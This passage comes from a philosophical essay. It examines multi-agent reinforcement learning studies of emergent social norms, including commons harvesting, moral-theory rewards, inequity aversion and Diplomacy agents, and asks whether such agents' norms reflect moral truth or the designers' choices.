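Köster and colleagues compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" declared which acts were unlawful and ordinary citizens enforced the law. In the simulation, the designers are the law speaker. A historian who found that Icelanders enforced a law energetically would learn something about Icelanders, but would not treat this as evidence that the law was just.

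### Worlds with no written rule

A more promising kind of experiment leaves out the list of forbidden acts. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can temporarily remove its rival from the game by hitting it twice with a beam. This earns no points directly, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

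Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed rival stayed away, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting. The agents learned to attack more often when apples were scarcer or absences longer. A researcher who had tested only part of this range might have concluded, with equally good data, that self-taught agents are naturally peaceful or that they are naturally violent.

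*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a world closer to the invented fishery. An apple's chance of growing back at each step is 10% if more than four apples remain nearby, 5% if three or four do, 1% if one or two do, and zero if none does. A patch that the agents strip stays bare until the episode ends. Agents again have a beam, which removes whoever it hits for 25 steps and carries no reward or penalty of its own.

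For about the first 900 episodes of training, the agents wandered, ate what they found and learned not to use the beam. They then became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the orchard in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

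However, the agents had learned to shoot each other rather than to take less. Shooting left fewer of them harvesting at any moment, and when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable. They also found that, late in training, an agent did better by using the beam no matter how many others used it, so the equilibrium was for every agent to shoot. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had held their fire.

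Nobody programmed this outcome, and a designer who wanted to demonstrate the virtue of restraint would hardly have chosen it, so it counts against the suspicion that such experiments can only produce what their designers hoped for. But the outcome also depends on the beam. The designers made violence painless and temporary, and its only drawback for the shooter was the time spent aiming. The agents had eight possible actions, which were six movements, standing still and shooting, so it is not very surprising that their solution involved shooting. They had no way to bargain, promise, share or complain. Perolat and colleagues point out this difference from humans, who negotiate and appeal to officials when they manage a common resource.

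Walls also had a large effect. Perolat and colleagues built maps with the same apples in the same places and changed only how easily an agent could keep others out of a region. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one took a much larger share. With more entrances or no walls, this advantage disappeared. On another map, which had single entrances and one especially fertile region, the other agents never caught up. The answer to whether self-taught agents favour equality would therefore depend on the map's layout.

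Real fishing communities sometimes divide the water into territories, and Perolat and colleagues note the resemblance. It may well reflect something real, since a bay with a narrow mouth is easier to guard than open sea. That would be useful evidence about when people can defend a territory, but not about whether the people kept out have a legitimate complaint.

A defender of self-play would most like to find agents reaching the same solution as humans, and this happened in a clean-up game, where apples grow only while enough agents do the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. In DeepMind's post about the berry study, Köster and colleagues report that agents in such a game learned to take turns at cleaning, as human players had. The environment also allowed other solutions, such as dividing the territory.

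Both groups played in the same artificial world, so the match between their behavior is good evidence that turn-taking works there, much as the match between AlphaZero's openings and human openings was evidence about chess. Concluding that people *ought* to take turns requires a further premise about fairness or the value of a clean river. The game also leaves out hard cases. If every agent can clean, nobody has to decide whether an agent that cannot clean should still eat.

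Researchers can go further and let the content of the norms change during the experiment. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) represents a group's norms as a grid of numbers. Each number sets how much the holder of one role rewards or fines the holder of another. The numbers start random, and a program repeatedly alters them, keeping a change if it increases the group's average payoff minus a penalty for complexity. The resulting norms reward individuals for taking on roles that the group needs but that would otherwise earn too little.

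This comes closer to discovering a rule than anything in the berry world. But the designers still supplied the roles, the reward for each role, and the standard by which one norm replaces another. They also made punishment compulsory, so no individual can refuse to apply a norm. Yaman and colleagues describe the environment as a major factor in which norms are effective. They give the example of a norm that encourages farmers to become soldiers, which could save a group with hostile neighbours but would waste labour in a group without any.

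Designers often choose who counts as a party when they describe the game, which makes the choice easy to overlook. In Wolfpack, the other game that Leibo and colleagues introduced, two wolves hunt a prey animal. When one wolf catches it, both receive a reward if the other is nearby, and the researchers measure cooperation by the number of wolves present at each capture. By this measure, a hunt that goes well for both wolves is a cooperative success, whatever happens to the prey. Wolves trained in this game could learn to spare the prey only if doing so somehow increased their own reward.

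Designers also check that a world poses the problem they have in mind. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a collection of social-dilemma worlds and verify each with a Schelling diagram, which plots how much an agent earns from cooperating or defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. This is good practice for research on social dilemmas, but it means the researchers have already confirmed that the group does better when its members cooperate. Agents that then learn to cooperate have found a solution the researchers could already recognise.

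These worlds do not count as independent tests, because they are not the work of separate teams. Joel Leibo of DeepMind co-wrote the studies of berries, Gathering, the commons and social roles, as well as SocialJax. The berry world, Gathering and the commons also share much of their design, including small grids, edible rewards and a beam. Such overlap is normal within a research programme.

### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

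A defender of self-play can reply that every learner needs an environment, and that supplying one is different from supplying the answers. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, for example, but it learned how to play well by playing against itself.

This reply has a history in the study of AI. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero had the title *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* and described the program as starting "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was overstated. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, writes the abilities of any thinking system as

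cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*),

where *a* stands for its built-in algorithms, *r* for its built-in ways of representing things, *k* for its built-in knowledge and *e* for its experience. (His *r* has nothing to do with the probability *r* in the model of agreement.) A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*, such as a procedure for adjusting to rewards.

AlphaGo Zero was further from a blank slate than DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the joystick moves. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in a tree search, which simulates continuations before each move, and a type of network layer that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. They left out this use of symmetry in the chess version because a rotated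 chessboard is a different position, a choice that Marcus says they presumably made from their own knowledge of the games. One of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors, Fan Hui, had been European Go champion four times.

The reply is that none of this built-in structure specifies which moves are good. AlphaGo Zero's developers claimed only that it had no knowledge "beyond basic rules", and a person can know the rules of Go for years and still play badly. Nobody gave the program its unconventional strategies. Tree search makes good moves easier to find, but a move is good because of its consequences under the rules. Marcus argues that the program succeeded partly because people had built the right structure into it, which is compatible with its having discovered the strategy for itself.

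The reply fails for the berry experiment because the designers chose which berry colours were forbidden and rewarded agents for punishing any agent that ate those berries. If AlphaZero's programmers had rewarded it for opening with a particular pawn, its preference for that opening would not have been a discovery either.

The commons experiment better supports the claim that self-play agents can develop norms that their designers did not write. Perolat and colleagues supplied apples, walls and a beam, and their agents learned that they could benefit from guarding a region and that an orchard lasts longer with fewer harvesters. These results follow from the rules, as every good Go strategy does, but in both cases the agents had to find them.

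The orchard simulation does not support the claim that its agents' norms are evidence of moral truth, because its rules, unlike those of Go, do not define success. If changing the walls makes an equal population unequal, we need not conclude that inequality has become fair.

Variation in the agents' verdicts between worlds does not by itself discredit them, because morality is sensitive to circumstances. It may be wrong to press farmers into military service in peacetime and permissible during an invasion, so a source that tracked moral truth should give different verdicts in different worlds. But agents that merely followed their incentives would also vary. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which differences between worlds are morally relevant, which is a large part of what the agents were supposed to help with.

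Designers can also copy features of the real world instead of inventing them. Overfished stocks recover slowly, for example, and a regrowth rule based on that fact reflects no one's opinion about fishing. This is probably the best way to limit the designers' influence through the environment. But designers still have to choose which facts to copy, and a simulation could model fish realistically while leaving out hunger, old age and children.

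The dispute about AlphaZero concerned what programmers had put inside the agent, which Marcus's formula represents as *a*, *r* and *k*. In a simulated society, the experience *e* comes from a world that people designed, so their choices would still be part of the agent's training even if everything human were removed from the agent itself. An agent that began as a blank slate would, if anything, depend more on those choices, since it would have nothing else to learn from.

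## What designers put into rewards and motives

The environment limits what agents can do, and the reward determines which of the possible behaviours they learn. In the berry experiment, the designers rewarded agents for punishing offenders. Other designers write a whole moral theory into the reward, or give agents motives modelled on human guilt, envy or conformity. The less moral content a reward has, the harder it is to attribute the resulting norms to the designers' values. But rewards with little moral content tend to produce fewer norms that humans would recognise.

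### Rewards written from moral theories

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defection *dominates*, meaning that a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1.

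Now suppose each player's reward is the total of both players' points. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting earns 4 + 1 = 5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1 + 4 = 5 and defecting earns 2 + 2 = 4. Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does. If two agents learn to cooperate under this reward, their designers could have predicted it from these sums, even though the agents may seem to have overcome their selfishness.

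Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this game, with these payoffs, to study agents whose rewards come from moral theories. Each agent plays the same partner 10,000 times and observes only the two moves of the previous round. The agents differ in their rewards:

- The *selfish* agent receives its own points.
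- The *utilitarian* agent receives the total of both players' points, after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.
- The *deontological* agent, named after theories of duty, loses 5 points if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round.
- The *virtue-equality* agent receives 1 minus the gap between the two players' points divided by their total.
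- The *virtue-kindness* agent receives 5 points whenever it cooperates.

A sixth agent mixes the equality and kindness rewards. The table shows the reward for one round and omits the mixed agent and the deontological agent, whose reward depends on the previous round.

| Agent | Both cooperate | It defects, partner cooperates | It cooperates, partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
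| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times. The selfish agent learned to always defect. By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated, both with one another and with the selfish agent, which exploited them in every run. The kindness agent's cooperation is unsurprising, since it was rewarded for cooperating.

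Two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half of the runs. An equality agent's reward is the same when both players cooperate as when both defect, so it has a reason to match its partner but no reason to prefer 3 points each to 2 points each. Philosophers raise a similar problem, the levelling-down objection, against the view that equality is valuable in itself. The equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning. With longer training, it slowly became cooperative.

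The deontological agent kept cooperating with a selfish partner in every run. It loses points only for defecting after the partner has cooperated, so once the partner always defects, the agent's reward is zero whatever it does. Under the published learning rule, its estimated values for cooperating and defecting are then exactly equal, and the program presumably breaks ties in favour of cooperation. If so, the agent's behaviour reflects a detail of the code and is not evidence that duty requires cooperating with someone who always defects.

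These experiments can still produce results that are not obvious from the reward formulas. For example, rewarding agents for equality produced less equality than rewarding them for kindness or for the total payoff. Tennant and colleagues wanted to find out how simplified moralities interact, and whether agents built on a single theory turn out exploitative or defenceless. Anyone who judges moral theories partly by what happens when people follow them could use such results. But the utilitarian agent would have learned to maximise the total payoff whether or not utilitarianism is true.

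Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, take a similar approach in a more complicated world. Their RAWL·E agents follow *maximin*, the principle of making the worst-off member of a group as well off as possible, which the designers took from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls proposed his principles of justice for a society's main institutions, so the designers themselves chose to apply maximin to every move an agent makes.

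In one version, four agents each harvest berries on their own plot, and some plots grow more than others. Agents lose health at every step, regain some by eating, and can throw berries to one another. An agent's "well-being" is the number of days it could survive on its health and its berries. A RAWL·E agent gains 0.4 points if the lowest well-being in the group rises and loses 0.4 if it passes up a chance to raise it.

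Woodgate and colleagues compare RAWL·E agents with agents that lack the maximin term. The designers reward generosity in both kinds, giving 0.5 points for throwing a berry to another agent. A comparison agent earns 1 point for eating a berry, twice what it earns for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.8 for eating, an adjustment meant to keep it from collecting more reward than the comparison agents. When a RAWL·E agent can help a worse-off neighbour, the maximin term adds 0.4 for throwing and subtracts 0.4 for eating, so the agent earns 0.9 by throwing and 0.4 by eating.

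The RAWL·E agents more often learned to throw berries when they were healthy and a neighbour was not. The lowest well-being in the group averaged 10.82 days, compared with 7.18 in the comparison group, and total well-being was 59.80 compared with 51.50. The Gini index, a measure of inequality on which 0 is perfect equality, was 0.10 compared with 0.20. The worst-fed agent also ate slightly more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

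Woodgate and colleagues build a moral theory into their agents. They argue that agents that learn norms from existing behaviour may copy unjust behaviour, and that the fact that people do something doesn't show that they ought to. They prefer principles that philosophers have justified by reasoning. This is a sensible way to design a considerate machine, but the designers had settled the case for helping the worst off before the agents started to learn. In the earlier model, *s*, the probability that the design merely reproduces the human view, is therefore close to 1 for the claim that we should help the worst off.

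### Motives copied from people

A less open way to build in morality is to give agents a *social preference*, a concern with how others are doing, without any theory of right and wrong. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed an influential formula in 1999. If player *i* receives *x*ᵢ and there are *n* players, then *i*'s utility is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [αᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

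where each sum runs over the other players *j*. The number α measures how much the player dislikes being behind and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α. A player with β = 0.5 would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone poorer.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperator finishes 3 points ahead, so exploiting is worth 4 − 3β. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, because nobody is ahead, so the player prefers it to exploiting if β > 1/3. Against a defector, however, cooperating is worth 1 − 3α and defecting is worth 2, so the player defects. If both players have β above 1/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the reward does not determine which one they reach.

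Fehr and Schmidt developed the formula to explain how people behave in experiments. In the *ultimatum game*, for instance, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Most proposers offer 40–50% and almost none offer less than 20%. Responders often reject low offers. These results are human moral data. An agent with this formula in its reward has never seen them, but its designers have given it a summary. If a norm of fairness emerges among such agents, at least part of it came from people.

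A designer who adopts the formula also leaves out people who enjoy being ahead of others, whose β would be negative. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but exclude them because they have almost no influence on the outcome of the experiments in question.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues built the inequity-aversion formula into agents that play in groups of five (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, 2018). The agents play Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, and Harvest, a version of the orchard game in which a stripped patch stays bare. They can fine one another and, unlike people, can see a running score of everyone's rewards. Ordinary selfish learners failed to cooperate in either game.

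Hughes and colleagues describe the dislike of being ahead as a simple model of guilt and the dislike of being behind as a simple model of envy. Guilt helped in Cleanup and envy did not. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five was envious. Hughes and colleagues explain that selfish agents struggle because the harm from free-riding arrives much later than the benefit. A guilty agent loses reward as soon as it pulls ahead, while an envious one fines greedy neighbours soon after they act. If the health of the orchard in Harvest is a reason to favour a motive, it favours envy over guilt, though moralists usually condemn envy.

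Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is far below 1/3, but that threshold applies to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the longer games, the agents compare running scores that fade over time, so one extra apple reduces a guilty agent's reward at many steps. If the scores faded by 5% per step, a one-apple lead would subtract 0.05 × 20 = 1 point in total, which equals the reward for the apple.

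Searching for the values that work best is normal engineering. It is also another way for the designers' preferences to affect the result, because someone has to decide which outcome counts as "best".

### Motives to conform

In the berry experiment, the designers chose the forbidden colours, but designers can also leave the content of the norm open and supply only the motive to uphold one. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give each agent a classifier that learns from a public record of punishments which behaviour the group tends to punish. An agent gains reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group will punish, and loses twice as much for punishing anything else.

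In one game, agents can replant berries in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a group benefits from settling on one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and no agent prefers blue. Groups with the conformity motive were better at settling on one colour and collected more reward than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

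Some of these groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant blue early in training and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned this pattern and the motive to conform kept it in place. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that nothing their agents do has any "objective normative status".

The designers had no stake in blue berries, so this design largely keeps their own opinions out of the norm. But chance then determines which norm emerges, and the agents would have defended red, green or blue equally. If one of the colours had been unjust, they would have been just as likely to settle on it, which makes *r* and *f* equal.

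In a second game, Vinitsky and colleagues also let the classifiers keep learning throughout training instead of freezing them partway. The group's reward rose sharply and then fell. The norms in the main experiments may therefore have been stable partly because the designers fixed the agents' view of what the group disapproves of.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) does not use punishment. Its agents assume from the start that everyone may be following shared rules, and they infer the rules from what others do. If an agent walks past an apple it could easily have eaten, the others become more confident that a rule forbids eating it. Agents then comply because breaking a rule they believe exists reduces their reward. The designers supplied 68 candidate rules, including some that forbid taking apples from another agent's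 territory and others that require cleaners to clean a polluted river.

Three agents that began without shared rules came to agree on some within 300 steps, but many of these rules served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that the built-in penalty for breaking a rule is responsible, since it can keep agents following almost any rule once they believe in it.

They also had a newcomer watch three experienced agents that followed five rules. The newcomer identified 83% of those rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it inferred were among the five. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones. Others were mistakes, such as a ban on moving while the river was more than 55% polluted. The agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river so regularly that they never had occasion to move in those conditions, and the newcomer inferred that doing so was forbidden.

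These agents come closer to making moral judgements than a reward-trained fishing agent, because they represent rules explicitly and distinguish them from mere desires. But when they are highly confident in a rule, they are only confident that others follow it. A visitor to a slave-owning society could learn all its rules this way without finding out that slavery was wrong.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiment is not fully independent of the earlier ones. They work outside DeepMind, but they built their world in DeepMind's Melting Pot simulator and combined elements of its existing games, including the orchard and the clean-up task.

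### Is selfish reward neutral?

The remaining option is to reward each agent only for what it collects. Norms that emerged under such a reward would be the most impressive, because no designer would have rewarded agents for following them, but they are also the hardest to get. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that learners that share no information usually cannot resolve social dilemmas unless the environment has special features. Selfish agents can still learn reciprocity under some training conditions, and the payoffs also affect whether they cooperate. Tennant and colleagues also tested a game in which mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points and exploiting a cooperator earns 4. The selfish agent reached mutual cooperation with most of the moral agents in over 55% of runs.

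A selfish reward is not morally neutral, even though it contains no theory of fairness. If the designers award one point per apple, then rest, company and freedom of movement matter to the agents only if they help them get apples. A norm that confined every agent to a small plot would not lower their reward if the plot had enough fruit, so the agents would have no grounds to object to it, although people would object to living that way.

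The designers also decide whose benefit counts. A selfish agent gives no weight to anyone else's apples, which is how it should act under *ethical egoism*, a theory most moral philosophers reject. No agent gives weight to creatures without a reward, such as the prey in Wolfpack. It would be odd to treat egoism as the absence of a moral assumption, although egoism may be a useful starting point because few designers believe it.

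How far ahead an agent looks depends on its *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. When the agent compares actions, a reward that is *t* steps away counts for only γᵗ of its full value. Suppose that a lone agent can eat the last apple in a patch for 1 point, after which nothing grows there, or leave it and collect 0.1 apples per step on average from the next step on. Leaving it is worth

0.1(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.1γ/(1 − γ).

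At γ = 0.9 this comes to 0.9, so the agent eats the apple. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 9.9, so the agent leaves it. The two agents differ only in a number that the designers chose, though an observer might call the first greedy and the second prudent. How much weight the future deserves is a disputed moral question.

Selfish agents can learn without anyone comparing their rewards. If the designers tripled one player's points in the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players would still do better by defecting. The comparison matters once the designers add the rewards together. Suppose they triple player B's points and give both players the total. If A cooperates, the total is 3 + 9 = 12 when B cooperates and 1 + 12 = 13 when B defects. If A defects, the totals are 4 + 3 = 7 and 2 + 6 = 8. B therefore always defects, and A always cooperates, since 12 beats 7 and 13 beats 8. Without the tripling, both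 players would cooperate, so changing the units of B's points leads B to exploit A every time.

The utilitarian, RAWL·E and inequity-averse designs all assume that one agent's points are worth the same as another's. With a purely selfish design, researchers make this assumption only when they report the group's total or its inequality. Economists have argued for about a century over whether such comparisons of human well-being have any factual basis, but in a simulation the designers decide how agents' points compare when they choose the units.

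### The comparison with evolution

A defender of self-play can reply that nobody's rewards are neutral. Natural selection gave humans hunger, pain, love of their children and probably some version of guilt and envy, because these helped our ancestors reproduce. If the agents' norms are suspect because something other than moral truth shaped their rewards, human moral judgements should be suspect for the same reason. Philosophers call this kind of argument against human morality an *evolutionary debunking argument*, and they disagree about whether it succeeds.

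The reply is a fair answer to critics who dismiss the agents only because reward differs from moral truth. Those critics need to explain why human judgement should track the truth any better. But if the reply succeeds, it makes human judgement less credible without making the agents more credible. Someone persuaded by it should doubt the verdicts of both, even when they agree.

The comparison with natural selection also doesn't address the problem of the designers as a common cause. Designers have moral opinions before they start and can change a reward when they dislike the result, whereas natural selection was not guided by an existing moral opinion and did not keep adjusting human motives until people endorsed a particular view of fairness.

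Designers are products of evolution too. If evolution gave people an unjustified bias, say towards their own group, a designer with that bias might reward agents for helping their team-mates and see nothing wrong with it. With inequity aversion, designers pass on a human motive even more directly, because they copy it from measurements of human behaviour. Agents with human-like motives are therefore poorly suited to revealing where evolution has biased us. Agents that collect apples for themselves may be better suited, but we can learn less about fairness from them.

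There may also be a difference between having a reward and knowing why it matters. Someone who has been burned arguably knows something about why burning people is wrong, even though evolution is responsible for the pain. An agent that loses 10 points has no comparable knowledge unless losing points feels like something, and there is little reason to believe it does for the agents in these experiments. This argument will not convince anyone who thinks our belief that pain is bad is itself just a useful product of evolution.

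Humans can also oppose their own motives. People who want revenge have argued that it is wrong and built courts to restrain it. This gives humans a way to correct some of what evolution gave them, although it may only set one evolved motive against another. The agents described here can learn better ways to obtain their rewards, but none of them can question whether those rewards are worth obtaining.

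## How the learning procedure selects a norm

Two teams could use the same environment and reward and still end up with different norms, because most games have more than one *equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In two-player zero-sum games this doesn't matter, since every equilibrium gives the same payoffs. In other games, equilibria can differ in who gets what, and neither rationality nor the reward determines which one a population reaches. Game theorists call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*. In a self-play experiment, the learning procedure selects the equilibrium through the choice of training partners, each agent's assumptions about them, and chance events early in training.

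### Many norms fit the same reward

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, two selfish players, A and B, get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single round, they would both defect. If they play repeatedly with a discount factor γ of 0.9, each of the three patterns below is an equilibrium, provided that both players expect that pattern and that each will defect forever if the other departs from it.

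| Expected pattern | A's average per round | B's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| B always cooperates, A defects every third round | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Both always defect | 2 | 2 |

In the second pattern, B could earn 2 points instead of 1 by defecting in the round in which A exploits it. But it would then get 2 points in every later round, which is less than the 2.33 it averages by following the pattern. The pattern with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium.

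The *folk theorem* generalises this. If players are patient enough, any achievable set of average payoffs can result from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can hold it to. In this game, that minimum is 2 points a round. So when selfish agents settle on fair cooperation, we can't conclude that their rewards required it, because the same rewards also support exploitation.

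### Diplomacy

The best measurements of this problem come from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by holding 18. Everyone issues orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk. When a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or 14.3%.

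*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. On each turn, a neural network proposes plausible orders for every player and a search procedure looks for an approximate equilibrium among them. DORA plays its part of that equilibrium, and training then adjusts the network to match the search results more closely. Because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions, the procedure also tries small variations on promising orders.

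DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games of a two-player version, France against Austria, after a correction for luck. The theory behind self-play applies to this version because it is zero-sum. DORA was still some way from optimal play, since a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time.

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, one of the comparison agents, which combines training on 46,148 human games with a search procedure. SearchBot's average score against people on a popular Diplomacy website was 26.6%. DipNet is an older, weaker agent that imitates human play.

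| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA was average at best among six SearchBots, and SearchBot did not do well among six DORAs, so neither was simply the better player. DORA's skill did help it somewhat outside its own group, since it beat the 14.3% par among DipNets, the weaker human-like agents.

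Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had reached an equilibrium very different from the human one. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the order it supports, so when there are two equally good ways to attack a region, a group can settle on either. A newcomer that has learned the other way will fail to match its allies. This explanation fits the scores well, but we cannot tell from them which conventions were responsible.

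The last two rows of the table matter most for the idea of a moral witness. The two DORAs had the same game, reward and learning algorithm, and differed only in their random seed, but each did badly among copies of the other. The two runs produced incompatible conventions, which is a reason not to treat either set as a discovery about how the powers of Europe should treat one another.

This also weakens an argument for self-play. In the earlier model, the agents' rejection of a human opinion was fairly strong evidence against it, because a leak would have made them agree. But suppose a game has two equilibria, only one of which matches the human norm, and chance picks between them whether or not the norm is right. Then *r* and *f* are both 0.5, and neither agreement nor disagreement is evidence about whether the norm is right.

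### What human data changed

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a successor called Diplodocus that stays closer to human play. It starts from a fixed policy τ that imitates people. An agent with policy π then maximises

expected reward − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's action probabilities stray from the human ones, and λ sets how much straying costs.

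With this penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ · exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the action's expected reward. Suppose people choose order X 90% of the time and order Y 10% of the time. If the two orders are equally good, the agent keeps the human proportions, whereas plain self-play could have settled on either. If Y's expected reward is 0.1 higher and λ is 0.1, the agent chooses Y about 23% of the time. At λ = 0.01, it chooses Y almost always. Human habit therefore determines how the agent chooses between equally good options, but a large enough difference in expected reward overrides it. During its search, Diplodocus models players as having a range of λ values, most of them higher than its own, so it predicts that the others will play more conventionally than it does.

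In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one AI agent and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% on average, while DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 players who completed at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to establish that Diplodocus beats the best humans. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

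Even when the researchers started with an imitation of people, the agent's moves diverged from human ones as training went on if they left out the penalty. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also relied on human data in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*. They gave language models three principles drawn from 3,456 human interactions, and the models coordinated better with people at a simulated road crossing.

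The Diplodocus researchers compare the problem to language. Agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not invent English, and would then be poor partners for English speakers, but this would not be evidence against English. Some human norms may be conventions of this kind, such as which side of the road to drive on or who speaks first at a meeting. Others, such as the norm against torture, seem not to be, but a researcher can't tell which kind a norm is from self-play agents' failure to develop it alone.

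### Training without arbitrary conventions

Researchers have also tried to remove arbitrary conventions without using human data. They often use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give a limited number of hints to build five coloured stacks. Agents that train with copies of themselves score very highly, partly by developing private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell the partner to play its leftmost card. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call such codes "handshakes" and note that they fail with humans and with agents from other training runs.

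In a lever game, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. In self-play, an agent and its copy will usually settle on one of the nine, but a separate run will probably settle on a different one.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) trains agents with a method called Other-Play, which randomly relabels the game for the training partner in ways that leave the rewards unchanged. An agent that pulls lever 4 is then paired with a copy of itself whose "lever 4" could be any of the nine interchangeable levers, so it earns 1/9 of a point on average. The tenth lever is unique, so relabelling never moves it, and two agents that pull it reliably earn 0.9 points. Agents in separate training runs all learn to pull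 it. In Hanabi, the method made agents better partners for both unfamiliar AI agents and people.

Other-Play looks useful for the proposal because the norms it produces depend less on the accidents of one run. But the designers have to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi this follows from the rules, which stay the same if blue and red are swapped. In a simulated society, the choice can be close to a moral judgement. If the designers declare agents of different colours interchangeable, the agents can't learn to favour one colour over another, and their impartiality comes from the designers.

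Cui and colleagues avoid the list of symmetries by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play well with the one before it. The designers supply the first agent, which acts at random, instead of a list. People use many specialised conventions, and *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that agents trained by methods that avoid conventions fail to coordinate with partners that use them.

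### Dividing a cake

A convention can also decide how much each agent gets. In the 1990s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms used a bargaining game to explain how a norm of equal division might have evolved. Two agents each demand 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise neither gets anything. Demands that earn more than the population's average become more common, whether because successful agents have more offspring or because others imitate them. This process resembles reinforcement learning, which also makes behaviour more frequent when it brings above-average rewards.

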